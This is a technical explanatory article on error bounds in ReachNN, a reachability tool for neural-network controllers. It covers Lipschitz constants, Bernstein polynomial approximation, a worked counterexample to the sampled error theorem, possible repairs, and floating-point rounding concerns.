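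The constant for a layer combines the weights with the slope of the activation function. The norm ‖W‖ of the weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch the distance between two points. For a layer with one neuron, it is the length of the weight vector, so the cooling controller's weights of 1 and −1 give a norm of √2. On the first input box, the neuron's weighted sum ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the neuron can be on, and the algorithm returns L = √2. This is exact, because while the neuron is on, raising the temperature and lowering the target by equal amounts changes the output by √2 times the distance moved.

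Without range information, the Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W‖ for a tanh or ReLU layer and ‖W‖/4 for a sigmoid layer, because the slope of the activation function is at most 1 for tanh and ReLU and 1/4 for sigmoid. ReachNN tightens these bounds using the ranges from the interval pass. For example, the slope of tanh is largest at zero and decreases on both sides, so if a neuron's weighted sum stays away from zero, the largest slope is at the end of its range nearest zero.

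| Activation function | Slope at z | Largest slope for any z | Largest slope for z in [−2, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.25 | 0.197 |
| tanh | 1 − tanh²(z) | 1 | 0.42 |
| ReLU | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

For a sigmoid or tanh layer, the algorithm multiplies ‖W‖ by the largest slope of any neuron in the layer. For a ReLU layer, it removes the weights of every neuron that cannot switch on and takes the norm of what remains. The printed derivation of the ReLU rule uses uᵢ both for the upper end of a neuron's range and in place of its bias, the constant added to the weighted sum. The rule is sound only if uᵢ means the upper end of the range. For example, the neuron max(0, x − 0.5) has a negative bias, but its weighted sum plus bias reaches 0.5 on [0, 1], so removing it would give L = 0 for a function whose slope reaches 1.

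Each layer has its own rule and the results are multiplied together, so the activation function can change from one layer to the next. This lets ReachNN handle a controller with ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output.

### Why the product is usually far too large

The product is a valid Lipschitz constant but rarely the smallest one. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, a 2018 paper, points out that the product can be too large even if every factor is the best possible for its layer. For example, the toy loop's network, max(0, −x) − max(0, x), has hidden weights −1 and 1 and output weights 1 and −1, so both norms are √2 and their product is 2. But the network computes −x, whose smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. The hidden layer reaches its factor of √2 only if both neurons respond to a change in x, and at any x other than zero just one of them is on.

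The excess multiplies with depth. Suppose a network has ten hidden layers, each with two ReLU neurons that receive the value from the layer before in the same split form. The network outputs x or −x, so its true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 1,024. ReachNN's ranges help if the input stays on one side of zero. On [0.8, 1.0], the algorithm finds that one neuron in each hidden layer is always off, and the product falls to 32. Some excess remains because the weights applied to the switched-off neurons' outputs still count in the next layer's norm.

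*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) writes the product bound as a product of separate maxima, one for each layer. The bound is exact only if a single state produces the steepest slope in every layer at once and the direction that each layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives another reason. The plain product of norms is a valid bound for every activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including those whose slope can be −1, so it doesn't use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh lie between 0 and 1. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The product is again 2, but the network's slope is the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, so it cannot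 exceed 1 in size.

ReachNN's Lipschitz bound is also looser than necessary for sigmoid and tanh layers, because it uses a single slope for the whole layer. For example, two tanh neurons might read the same input x between 0 and 0.1, with the first computing tanh(10x + 3) and the second tanh(0.1x). The first is so close to its limit that its output hardly changes, and the second has a weight of only 0.1. The largest slope is 1, from the second neuron, and the norm of the weights is 10, almost entirely from the first. ReachNN multiplies them to get a bound of 10. Multiplying each neuron's weight by its own largest slope before taking the norm gives an equally sound bound of 0.14.

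The ranges also loosen with depth. Interval arithmetic treats the outputs of a layer as independent, just as the interval recipe treats the state and the control input. If two neurons both output x for x in [0, 1], and a neuron in the next layer takes their difference as input, that input is always 0, but the computed range is [−1, 1]. The ranges in later layers therefore tend to include zero, where the slopes of sigmoid and tanh are largest, and fewer ReLU neurons can be ruled out.

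Computing the smallest constant exactly isn't a practical alternative. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman, 2018) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the network's size. The paper also proposes SeqLip, an intermediate method that handles consecutive layers in pairs and can give much smaller bounds than the product. The product is quick to compute, and *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) traces it to work by Bartlett in 1996.

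The largest slope measured across many sampled states is only a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because the network may be steeper between the samples. An L that is too small can make ε too small, in which case Theorem 3.1 may not hold. An L that is too large leaves the theorem intact, but ReachNN then needs a wider error interval or more sample points at every control step.

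## The 2019 bound computed in advance: polynomial degree against box size

ReachNN can compute an error bound before evaluating the network at any grid point. This a priori bound depends only on a Lipschitz constant L that is valid on the input box, the degrees of the polynomial and the lengths of the box's sides. Huang and colleagues call it the naive theoretical error, or T-error, and acknowledge that it is often much too large. Raising the degrees or shrinking the box reduces it.

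### From the unit cube to the input box

The general bound for a Bernstein polynomial, (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ), applies to functions on the unit cube. ReachNN's input boxes have other sizes, so the proof has to account for the rescaling. Let w be the length of the longest side. A move of distance r inside the unit cube corresponds to a move of at most w·r inside the real box, and the network's output then changes by at most L·w·r. The rescaled network therefore has the Lipschitz constant L·w. Putting this into the general bound gives Theorem 3.8 of *ReachNN*:

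|P(x) − κ(x)| ≤ (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · w for every x in the input box.

The cooling controller max(0, x₁ − x₂) has Lipschitz constant L = √2, and its first input box is 0.2 wide in each input. With degree 1 in each input, the error bound is (√2/2) · √2 · 0.2 = 0.2, while the largest true error is 0.05. With degree 4 in each input, the bound falls to 0.1 and the largest true error to 0.0273.

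An error interval of ±0.2 is useless here, because the neuron's output on this box always lies between 0 and 0.2, while the polynomial with its error interval allows values from −0.2 to 0.4. After one control step the computed temperatures run from −0.1 to 0.3, twice the width of the true range. The interval recipe, which uses only the fact that the control input is between 0 and 0.2, gives −0.1 to 0.2. The extra width carries over to the next step, where the input box is 0.4 long in x₁ and the a priori bound is therefore 0.4. At degree 4 the computed temperatures run from −0.05 to 0.25, a range as wide as the interval recipe's. The polynomial gives a narrower range in the first step only above degree 4, although it also keeps the link between states and control inputs, which helps in later steps.

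If all m sides have length w, the bound at degree 1 is (L/2) · w · √m, which is L times the distance from the centre of the box to a corner. Replacing the network with its output at the centre gives the same guarantee, which is why the bound is so weak at degree 1. The degree-1 polynomial usually fits far better than this constant, but its a priori bound is no smaller.

For the cooling controller, we can calculate exactly how much the bound overstates the error. The error is largest at the centre of the box, where both coins in the probability reading are fair. The neuron's value at a random grid point is then 0.2 · max(0, K₁ − K₂)/d, where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of heads in d tosses of each coin. Its average is 0.1 times the probability that 2d fair tosses give exactly d heads. For degrees 1, 2 and 4, these probabilities are 1/2, 3/8 and 35/128, so the errors are 0.05, 0.0375 and 0.0273.

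The bound is 4 times the true error at degree 1 and about 3.5 times at high degrees. Three factors multiply to give the 3.5. The first is √2, because the neuron responds with slope √2 only when one temperature rises as the other falls, while the random grid point deviates equally in all directions. The second is 2, because the neuron is off at about half of the grid points that the coins select. The third is 1.25, because the proof replaces an average distance with the square root of the average squared distance, which is larger. A looser L would loosen the bound further, and ReachNN's L, a product of layer constants, is rarely exact.

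### Sides of unequal length

Theorem 3.8 treats every side as if it were as long as the longest one. A slightly more careful proof avoids this. The proof in *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks* adds up the variance of the random grid point input by input, and the same sum works in the box's own units. If side j has length wⱼ, the grid point's average squared distance from x along that side is at most wⱼ²/(4dⱼ), so

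|P(x) − κ(x)| ≤ (L/2) · √(w₁²/d₁ + … + wₘ²/dₘ).

The two forms agree if all sides of the box are equal, and otherwise the second form is smaller. In the four-variable benchmark of *ReachNN*, the initial set has sides of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. At degree 1, Theorem 3.8 gives 0.03L and the second form gives 0.023L.

The difference matters more for long, thin boxes, because it affects which input should get the higher degree. Suppose the target temperature is known to within 0.002, so the cooling controller's box is [0, 0.2] × [0.1, 0.102]. With degree 16 in x₁ and degree 1 in x₂, Theorem 3.8 gives 0.146, because the thin side contributes 1/d₂ = 1 to the sum and the long side only 1/16. The sharper form gives 0.035. Getting 0.035 from Theorem 3.8 would require raising both degrees to 32, which takes 1,089 coefficients instead of 34. Bernstein's construction allows a separate degree for each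 input, but Huang and colleagues used equal degrees in all their experiments.

### Half the width or four times the degree

If all m sides of the box have length w and all inputs have degree d, both forms reduce to (L/2) · w · √(m/d). Halving w or quadrupling d therefore halves the bound.

Halving every side splits the box into pieces, and each piece gets its own polynomial. For the cooling controller, this gives four squares with sides of 0.1. A polynomial of degree 1 on each square needs 4 coefficients, or 16 in total, and the a priori bound on each square is at most 0.1. A single polynomial of degree 4 on the whole box has the same bound but needs 25 coefficients. The true errors are also close, at 0.025 for the pieces and 0.0273 for the single polynomial. Because neighbouring squares share corners, the four small fits take only 9 runs of the network, while the single fit takes 25.

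The advantage of cutting grows as the error gets smaller:

| Fit for the cooling controller | Pieces | Coefficients | A priori bound | Largest true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1, whole box | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Degree 4, whole box | 1 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.0273 |
| Degree 1, each side cut in 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Degree 32, whole box | 1 | 1,089 | 0.035 | 0.0099 |
| Degree 1, each side cut in 5 | 25 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
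| Degree 400, whole box | 1 | 160,801 | 0.01 | 0.0028 |
| Degree 1, each side cut in 20 | 400 | 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

More inputs make both routes more expensive, but not equally. A polynomial of degree d in each of m inputs has (d + 1)ᵐ coefficients. Quadrupling the degree raises this to (4d + 1)ᵐ, while cutting every side in two gives 2ᵐ pieces with (d + 1)ᵐ coefficients each. Starting from degree 3, the counts are:

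| Inputs | Degree 3, whole box | Degree 12, whole box | Degree 3, every side cut in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 169 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 28,561 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4,826,809 | 262,144 |

The last two columns have the same a priori bound. With two inputs, shrinking the bound by a factor of 10 takes roughly 10,000 times as many coefficients for a single polynomial and 100 times as many for a piecewise one. In general, the first factor is the square of the second.

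The number of inputs also appears in the bound itself, through the factor √m. If the number of inputs goes from two to four while L and the width stay the same, the degree must double to keep the bound the same. Going from two inputs at degree 2 to four inputs at degree 4 raises the number of coefficients from 9 to 625.

### Smooth controllers and kinked ones

A sigmoid or tanh network has second derivatives, and its Bernstein polynomials converge faster than Theorem 3.8 suggests. If the second derivative along each input never exceeds M in size, the error is at most

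(M/8) · (w₁²/d₁ + … + wₘ²/dₘ).

*Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks* proves this kind of estimate on the unit cube with one degree for all inputs. *Bernstein Polynomial Model for Nonparametric Multivariate Density* (2019) gives the same rate, the sum of 1/dⱼ, when each input j has its own degree dⱼ.

Suppose the cooling controller computed tanh(x₁ − x₂) instead of max(0, x₁ − x₂). Its Lipschitz constant is again √2, so Theorem 3.8 still gives a bound of 0.2 at degree 1 on the first input box. The second derivative of tanh is at most 0.38 in absolute value for the values of x₁ − x₂ on this box, so the smooth bound is 0.0038. The true error is about 0.001, so the Theorem 3.8 bound overstates it by a factor of 200, compared with 4 for the ReLU neuron.

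ReachNN doesn't compute M, which doesn't exist for a ReLU network. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their error estimates are conservative because they assume only that the network is Lipschitz continuous, and they suggest using more information about the activation functions.

Both bounds depend on degree and width only through w²/d, so halving the width has the same effect as quadrupling the degree, whether or not the controller is smooth. For a smooth controller, either change cuts the error bound to a quarter instead of a half. Halving the bound for a smooth controller therefore only requires doubling the degree. Going from degree 3 to degree 6 takes 49 coefficients with two inputs and 2,401 with four, compared with 64 and 4,096 for halving every side of the box. If the bound has to fall to a quarter, halving the sides takes fewer coefficients than raising the degree.

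Sopasakis analyses a one-variable version of this trade-off, using Bernstein polynomials to enclose a control system's trajectory between two control updates. Cutting the time interval into N equal pieces gives an error of at most M/(8dN²), and the number of constraints in the optimisation problem is proportional to d·N. Doubling either N or the degree d therefore doubles the number of constraints, but doubling N cuts the error bound to a quarter, while doubling d only halves it. In the numerical example, most of the improvement came from cutting the interval, and a higher degree brought only modest gains. The example isn't a clean test of degree, though, because Sopasakis attributes most of the remaining excess to bounding two parts of the trajectory separately, which a higher degree cannot fix.

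Bernstein polynomials also have a weakness on small boxes. On an interval of width w, the degree-3 Bernstein polynomial of x² has an error of up to w²/12, even though x² is a polynomial of lower degree. Halving the interval divides this error by only four, whatever the degree of the Bernstein polynomial. A degree-3 Taylor expansion reproduces x² exactly, and for other smooth functions its error falls by a factor of about 16 each time the interval halves. The case for a Taylor expansion therefore gets stronger as the box shrinks, provided the network has the required derivatives.

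ReLU networks behave differently again, because the degree-1 polynomial is exact on any box that no kink crosses. In the cooling example, the kink x₁ = x₂ crosses two of the four squares and touches the other two only at a corner, so the error on the squares it only touches is zero. With each side cut into five, only 5 of the 25 pieces have any error. Cutting can therefore remove the error from most of the box, which raising the degree of a single polynomial never does.

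The a priori bound is 0 on the square where the neuron is always off, because 0 is a valid Lipschitz constant there. On the square where the neuron is always on, the polynomial is also exact, but L is √2 and the bound is 0.1.

Trained ReLU networks with dozens of neurons have many kinks, so whether a given box avoids them all has to be tested. For one two-input benchmark, Huang and colleagues sampled the gap between network and polynomial on a box with sides of length 0.2. The gap was about 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks and about 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network. The latter is the size of a rounding error, so the ReLU network was probably linear on the whole box.

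### Costs outside the fit

Cutting the box takes clearly fewer coefficients than raising the degree, but fitting the polynomial is only one part of a control step. Flow\* must also propagate the result through the plant's equation, and both refinements make that harder.

A higher Bernstein degree makes the polynomials inside Flow\* longer. A polynomial in n variables with total degree at most k can have C(n + k, n) terms. The 2019 experiments capped the degree in Flow\* at values from 5 to 12. With two initial-state variables, the lowest and highest caps allow 21 and 91 terms, and with four variables they allow 126 and 1,820. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 12 in each of two inputs contains a term of total degree 24, twice the highest cap, even if the state is a linear function of the initial state. Cutting off the powers above the cap loses some of the accuracy gained from the higher Bernstein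 degree.

The form in which the software stores the polynomial also matters. ReachNN\*, the 2020 version of the tool by Fan, Huang and colleagues, stores it as a list of powers with their coefficients. In this form, large terms of opposite sign cancel. The degree-2 Bernstein polynomial of |x − 1/2| is x² − x + 0.5, which stays between 0.25 and 0.5 on [0, 1], but adding the separate ranges of its three terms gives −0.5 to 1.5. At degree 12, the middle term of the Bernstein formula contains the factor 924 · x⁶(1 − x)⁶, which never exceeds 0.23 but has coefficients as large as 18,480 once multiplied out. Bounding such a polynomial term by term can lose far more accuracy than the better fit gained.

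Cutting the box into pieces keeps each polynomial short but increases the number of sets to track. If the cooling system's first input box is cut into four pieces, each piece has its own polynomial, so Flow\* must compute four flowpipes for the first control step. With the smallest valid error on each piece, the four results together cover temperatures from −0.0125 to 0.2125. A single degree-1 polynomial gives −0.025 to 0.225, so cutting halves the overestimate but takes four times the computation.

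In Sopasakis's problem, each piece only adds a few constraints to one optimisation, and solving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of pieces, whereas in reachability analysis each piece becomes a separate initial set for the next control step. If every piece then needs cutting again, a system with two state variables has 16 pieces after the second step and 1,024 after the fifth. Over the 35 control steps of the first benchmark in *ReachNN*, there would be more than 10²¹. A controller that pulls trajectories together avoids this, because the pieces shrink without further cutting. One can then divide the initial set once and run the tool on each part separately, as Ivanov and colleagues did with their 13 ranges of starting positions for the car on the hill.

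ReachNN does not subdivide boxes on its own and uses a single box at each control step. Huang and colleagues also kept the polynomial degrees low, using degree 1 in each input for every ReLU network. For the other networks, they used degree 3 with two inputs, degree 2 with three and degree 1 with four, so no polynomial had more than 27 coefficients. With four inputs at degree 1, the a priori bound is L times the longest side of the box. When the sides are equal, this is no better than the guarantee for a constant.

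## The 2019 bound from sample points, and whether it is sound

To compute its second error bound, ReachNN runs the network and the polynomial at many sample points, records the largest difference, and adds an allowance for the gaps between the points. Huang and colleagues call this bound the S-error. Unlike the a priori bound, it can come close to the true error.

The allowance is essential because measurements at the sample points alone don't bound the error between them. On its first input box, for example, the cooling controller matches its degree-1 polynomial at all four corners but differs from it by 0.05 at the centre. Adding sample points doesn't solve this in general. Three ReLU neurons can produce a triangular spike that is zero outside an interval of any chosen width, so a network can match a polynomial at every sample point and still differ from it in between. A Lipschitz constant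 limits how tall such a spike can be.

### From measurements to a bound

ReachNN cuts side j of the input box, which has length wⱼ, into pⱼ equal parts. This divides the box into p₁ × … × pₘ small boxes, or cells, and the tool samples the centre of each. Lemma 3.10 of *ReachNN* bounds the error within one cell. Let c be the centre and x any other point of the cell. The error at x is at most the sum of three numbers:

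- the change in the polynomial between x and c
- the measured error at c
- the change in the network between c and x

The network changes by at most L times the distance from c to x, and no point of the cell is further from c than half the cell's diagonal. The proof takes the polynomial to have the same Lipschitz constant L. The two changes together are then at most L times the whole diagonal. Theorem 3.11 takes the largest measured error over all the cells and gives

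ε = (largest measured error) + L · √((w₁/p₁)² + … + (wₘ/pₘ)²).

The last part is the sampling term. For the cooling controller, L = √2 and the a priori bound is 0.2. Different numbers of cells give these results:

| Cells | Largest measured error | Sampling term | Sampled bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.183 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.0495 | 0.04 | 0.0895 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.054 |

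Nine samples are enough here to give a tighter bound than the a priori one. With 10 × 10 cells, the largest measured error is slightly below the true maximum, because no cell has its centre in the middle of the box. With the bound of 0.054, the computed temperatures after one control step range from −0.027 to 0.227, compared with −0.1 to 0.3 under the a priori bound.

The sampled bound is also tighter when the controller is smooth, and computing it does not require second derivatives. For the tanh version of the cooling controller, the sampled bound with 100 × 100 cells is about 0.005, compared with an a priori bound of 0.2.

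Theorem 3.12 states that the sampled bound converges to the true maximum error as the number of cells grows. The measured error never exceeds the true maximum error, so the bound, if valid, exceeds the true maximum error by at most the sampling term, which shrinks towards zero.

### Choosing the number of cells

The user picks a target δ̄ for the sampling term, and Proposition 1 gives the number of cells along each side:

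pⱼ = L · wⱼ · √m / δ̄, rounded up.

Each cell side is then at most δ̄/(L√m) long, so the diagonal is at most δ̄/L and the sampling term is at most δ̄. Longer sides of the domain get more cells, which keeps the cells roughly cubic. For the cooling controller, a target of 0.01 requires 40 cells per side, or 1,600 in total, and a target of 0.001 requires 160,000 in total.

The count grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose the box has four inputs and sides of length 0.02, L is 10 and the target is 0.01. The rule gives 40 cells per side, so a single control step takes 2.56 million runs of the network. The degree-1 polynomial itself needs only 16. Doubling L multiplies the number of runs by 16.

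Huang and colleagues call this adaptive sampling because ReachNN recalculates the number of cells for each new box and its L. Within one box, all cells are the same size, which wastes some of the work. In the 10 × 10 grid, for example, the corner cell where the room is coldest and the target highest has a measured error of 0.0005, so by the lemma no error in that cell exceeds 0.0405. This is less than the 0.0495 already measured near the middle of the box, so a finer grid in that corner cannot improve the result. A tool could save many runs by splitting only the cells with the largest bounds.

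In the README of the 2020 code, Huang and colleagues advise setting the target according to how sensitive the system is. The choice matters because the target can make up nearly the whole bound. For the ReLU controller in their first benchmark, they used a target of 0.001 and reported an error bound of 0.0009995, so the measured error was almost zero and nearly all of the bound came from the sampling term.

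### The polynomial can be steeper than the network

The weak point of the proof is the claim that the polynomial has the network's Lipschitz constant L. For this, the proof cites *Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function*, whose theorem covers functions of one variable, while a controller usually has several inputs. The journal version of *ReachNN* has the same lemma and proof as the preprint. The 2020 paper on ReachNN\* refers to the 2019 paper for the details of the bound, and the README of the code mentions no correction.

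With two inputs the claim is false. Let f(x, y) = min(1, √(x² + y²)), the distance from the origin capped at 1, which has Lipschitz constant 1. On the unit square, f is 0 at the origin and 1 at the other three corners, so its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each input is x + y − xy. At the origin this polynomial has slope 1 in both x and y, so its slope along the diagonal x = y is √2, which is larger than the Lipschitz constant of f.

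Even a network with one ReLU neuron and a direct connection from the input can compute max(x, y) = x + max(0, y − x). This function also has Lipschitz constant 1 and the same values at the corners, so it has the same polynomial.

The polynomial is steeper than max(x, y) because its averaging combines slopes that the function has in different places. The function has slope 1 in x and slope 0 in y on one side of the line x = y, and the slopes swap on the other side, so they are never both 1 at the same point. At the origin, the polynomial gets its slope in x from the edge along the x-axis and its slope in y from the edge along the y-axis, so both are 1.

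The polynomial's slope in each input separately is an average of the function's slopes along grid edges, so it is at most L. With m inputs, its full slope is therefore at most √m · L. The function max(x₁, …, xₘ), for which L = 1, reaches this limit. Its degree-1 polynomial is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯(1 − xₘ), which has slope 1 in every input at the origin and so a full slope of √m there.

The Bernstein polynomial does keep the network's Lipschitz constant if distance means the sum of the absolute changes in the separate inputs instead of the straight-line distance. *Bivariate Cheney-Sharma operators on simplex* proves this on a triangle for a family of polynomials that includes a version of Bernstein's. For a box and degree 1, it follows from *Extreme values of the mass distribution associated with d-quasi-copulas via linear programming* (2024), which shows that a function linear in each input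 separately satisfies this kind of Lipschitz condition on the whole box if it does so at the corners. The degree-1 Bernstein polynomial is linear in each input separately and equals the network at the corners.

### A true error above the bound

The final bound can fail with three inputs, as the counterexample below shows. The false step in the proof alone doesn't prove this, because the lemma allows the network and the polynomial to change at their maximum rates in opposite directions, which seldom happens, so the bound could hold despite the error. The counterexample is a direct calculation, not a published result, and a reader can check each step by hand.

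On the unit cube, let

f(x, y, z) = min( max(−1, −√(y² + z²)), −0.3 + √((x − 1/2)² + y² + z²) ).

The first part is 0 on the x-axis and falls with distance from the axis until it reaches −1. The second part is a cone with its tip at (1/2, 0, 0), the midpoint of one edge of the cube, where it cuts a dip of depth 0.3 into the first part.

1. Each part has Lipschitz constant 1. The smaller of two functions with Lipschitz constant 1 also has Lipschitz constant 1, so L = 1 is valid for f.
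2. At the corners (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the first part is 0 and the second is 0.2, so f = 0. At the other six corners the first part is −1 and the second is positive, so f = −1.
3. The Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each input is therefore −(y + z − yz). Nothing in it reflects the dip, which contains no corner.
4. At (1/2, 0, 0), f is −0.3 and the polynomial is 0, so the error is 0.3.
5. With 10 cells per side, the centres nearest to the tip are (0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.05, 0.05). The distance from each to the tip is 0.0866, so f = −0.2134. The polynomial is −0.0975, and the measured error is 0.1159.
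6. No other centre gives a larger error. Inside the dip the error shrinks away from the tip, and outside the dip it is never above 0.086.
7. The cells have a diagonal of 0.1732, so the sampled bound is 0.1159 + 0.1732 = 0.2891.

The true error of 0.3 is larger than the bound. The lemma allows each function to change by at most 0.0866 between the tip and the nearest centre. The function f changes by exactly that much, but the polynomial changes by 0.0975 in the opposite direction.

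More samples reduce the shortfall but do not remove it. With 100 cells per side, the formula gives 0.2987, which is still too small. With 11 cells per side, it gives 0.304, which is valid, but only because an odd number of cells places a centre closer to the tip.

The square roots aren't essential to the failure. Replace f with

g(x, y, z) = min( −min(1, max(y, z, (y + z)/√2)), −0.285 + (|x − 1/2| + y + z)/√3 ).

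This function is piecewise linear with slope 1 or 0 on each piece, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. ReLU neurons can compute it exactly, since they can compute maxima, minima and absolute values. It has the same corner values as f, and so the same polynomial. With 10 cells per side, the largest measured error is 0.1009 and the sampled bound is 0.2741, but the error at (1/2, 0, 0) is 0.285. Theorem 3.11 is therefore false for ReLU networks, even with a correct Lipschitz constant.

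If the error bound is too small, the real controller may apply a control input that Flow\* didn't allow for, so a tool could in principle report that an unsafe system is safe.

### Repairing the bound

The 1987 theorem is enough for a correct proof if it is applied to one input at a time. Hold all inputs except one fixed. As a function of the remaining input, the polynomial is an average of one-variable Bernstein polynomials, each of which uses the network's values along one line of the grid. By the theorem each of them has Lipschitz constant L, so their average does too. Moving from the centre of a cell to another point, one input after the other, therefore changes the polynomial by at most L times the sum of the moves. Each move is at most half a cell side. The network's own change is still at most L times half the diagonal, so the sampling term becomes

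(L/2) · (sum of the cell's sides + cell's diagonal).

For a cell with m equal sides, this is (1 + √m)/2 times the 2019 term. The factor is 1 for one input, 1.21 for two, 1.37 for three and 1.5 for four. Keeping the sampling term at its old size requires smaller cells, which means 1.46 times as many samples with two inputs, 2.5 times with three and 5 times with four.

Another valid bound uses a separate Lipschitz constant Lⱼ for each input j, which limits how fast the network's output changes when only that input changes. The same argument then applies to both the polynomial and the network, and the sampling term is the sum over j of Lⱼ times the cell's side in direction j. A single pass through the network gives such constants by multiplying the absolute values of the weights and the largest slopes of the neurons. This ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights, so the result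 may be loose for deep networks.

A third version is often better and needs no extra runs of the network, because ReachNN already has the network's values at the grid points from building the polynomial. The polynomial's slope in input j cannot exceed Mⱼ, the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points in that direction. The polynomial's share of the sampling term is then half the sum over j of Mⱼ times the cell's side in direction j, and the network's share is L times half the diagonal, as before.

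The table compares the resulting error bounds for f and for the cooling controller, with 10 cells per side in both cases.

| Sampling term | Bound for f (true error 0.3) | Bound for the cooling controller (true error 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 formula | 0.289 (too small) | 0.0895 |
| One L, corrected | 0.352 | 0.0978 |
| One constant per input | 0.416 | 0.0895 |
| Grid slopes for the polynomial, L for the network | 0.302 | 0.0895 |

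The version with grid slopes is never larger than the corrected formula with a single L. It can be smaller than the unsound 2019 formula, because overestimating L increases only the network's part of the sampling term. If ReachNN's L for the cooling controller were twice the true constant, the sampling term would be 0.08 with the 2019 formula and 0.06 with grid slopes.

### Why the gap rarely shows

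The 2019 formula is valid whenever its L is at least (1 + √m)/2 times a true Lipschitz constant of the network. That is an overestimate of 21% with two inputs, 37% with three or 50% with four. ReachNN's product of layer constants is usually a much larger overestimate. For example, a network can compute max(y, z) as z + max(0, y − z) in two layers, whose norms multiply to about 2.3, although the true constant is 1. A ReLU network for the function g would have to chain several such steps, so ReachNN would almost certainly calculate an L large enough for the formula to give a valid bound. The counterexamples show that the theorem is false, but they don't show that any verdict reported in 2019 was wrong.

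However, the method does not guarantee that L is an overestimate. For example, suppose a network has two hidden ReLU neurons, whose weighted sums are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, and output weights of 1/√2 each. On the unit square it computes max(x, (x + y)/2). Both layers have norm 1, so ReachNN calculates L = 1, which is exact. The degree-1 polynomial is x + y/2 − xy/2, and its slope at the origin is √1.25, or about 1.12. This exceeds L, so the step in the proof fails with ReachNN's own L. The final bound still holds. With 10 × 10 cells it is 0.265, while the true error is 0.125. Nobody has shown that such slack must always remain, and training a network to have a small product of norms may reduce it.

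For several kinds of controller the original lemma needs no repair:

- If the network is linear on the box, the polynomial equals the network and has the same slope everywhere.
- If the network is a single neuron whose activation function has slope at most 1, as ReLU and tanh do, the polynomial's slope in each input is at most the size of that input's weight. The full slope is then at most the length of the weight vector, which is the L that the general norm rule assigns.
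- If there is only one input, the 1987 theorem applies directly.

The last case covers the later tool POLAR, in which Huang and colleagues use Bernstein polynomials to approximate the activation functions, which each take one number as input. The 2019 formula gives a sound sampled bound for a single activation function.

A smooth network on a small box is close to the linear case, because its slope hardly varies across the box and the polynomial's slope is almost the same. The gap is most likely to matter on large boxes with several kinks, and when the network has many inputs.

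### Errors in L and in the arithmetic

All these formulas assume that L is a valid Lipschitz constant on the whole input box. Both the rule for dropping ReLU neurons and the norm of each weight matrix need care. Software computes the norm iteratively, commonly by power iteration, which approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L slightly too small. Rounding the result up avoids this, as does using an upper bound on the norm, such as the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

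The input box must also contain every state in the computed set. Flow\* works with intervals and depends on MPFR, a library that lets a program choose the direction of rounding. If another part of the tool rounds the ends of the box inwards, a thin strip of states lies outside the region the samples cover.

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but the tools calculate with a fixed number of digits. According to Huang and colleagues, ReachNN\* uses Python code to build the polynomial and estimate its error, and the TensorFlow library to run the samples on a graphics processor. The 2020 paper doesn't discuss rounding in these parts or state their precision.

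For small networks, the rounding error in the samples is probably much smaller than the error bound. In single precision, which stores about seven decimal digits, each operation has a relative error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a neuron adds 20 products, each at most 1 in size, the computed sum is off by at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. In double precision, which stores about 16 digits, it is off by at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Later layers can magnify these errors by a factor of up to their Lipschitz constants. The bounds reported in 2019 lie between 0.001 and 0.025, so adding a small allowance to them would cover the rounding error. The gap of about 10⁻¹² that Huang and colleagues found for a ReLU network suggests that the 2019 experiments used double precision at least in part.

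Rounding error is a bigger risk in the polynomial than in the network, because ReachNN\* stores the polynomial as a list of powers and coefficients. The initial set of the first benchmark is [0.8, 0.9] × [0.5, 0.6], and the polynomials for the sigmoid and tanh controllers have degree 3 in each input. One of the weights in Bernstein's formula is then s³t³, where s = (x₁ − 0.8)/0.1 and t = (x₂ − 0.5)/0.1. This weight is never larger than 1 on the initial set, but written out in powers of x₁ and x₂ it has 16 terms, and at the corner (0.9, 0.6) one of them is larger than a million. The terms add up to exactly 1, but in single precision the rounding error in the largest term alone could be about 0.06, while the reported error bound for the sigmoid controller is 0.0077. In double precision it would be about 10⁻¹⁰.

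Rounding the coefficients does not by itself invalidate the sampled bound, because the polynomial need not be exactly Bernstein's. The samples must test the same polynomial that Flow\* receives, and the allowance must cover its slope and the errors made in evaluating it. A tool can guarantee this by running the error estimate in interval arithmetic with outward rounding, but that would slow down the sampling, which is already the slowest part of the method.

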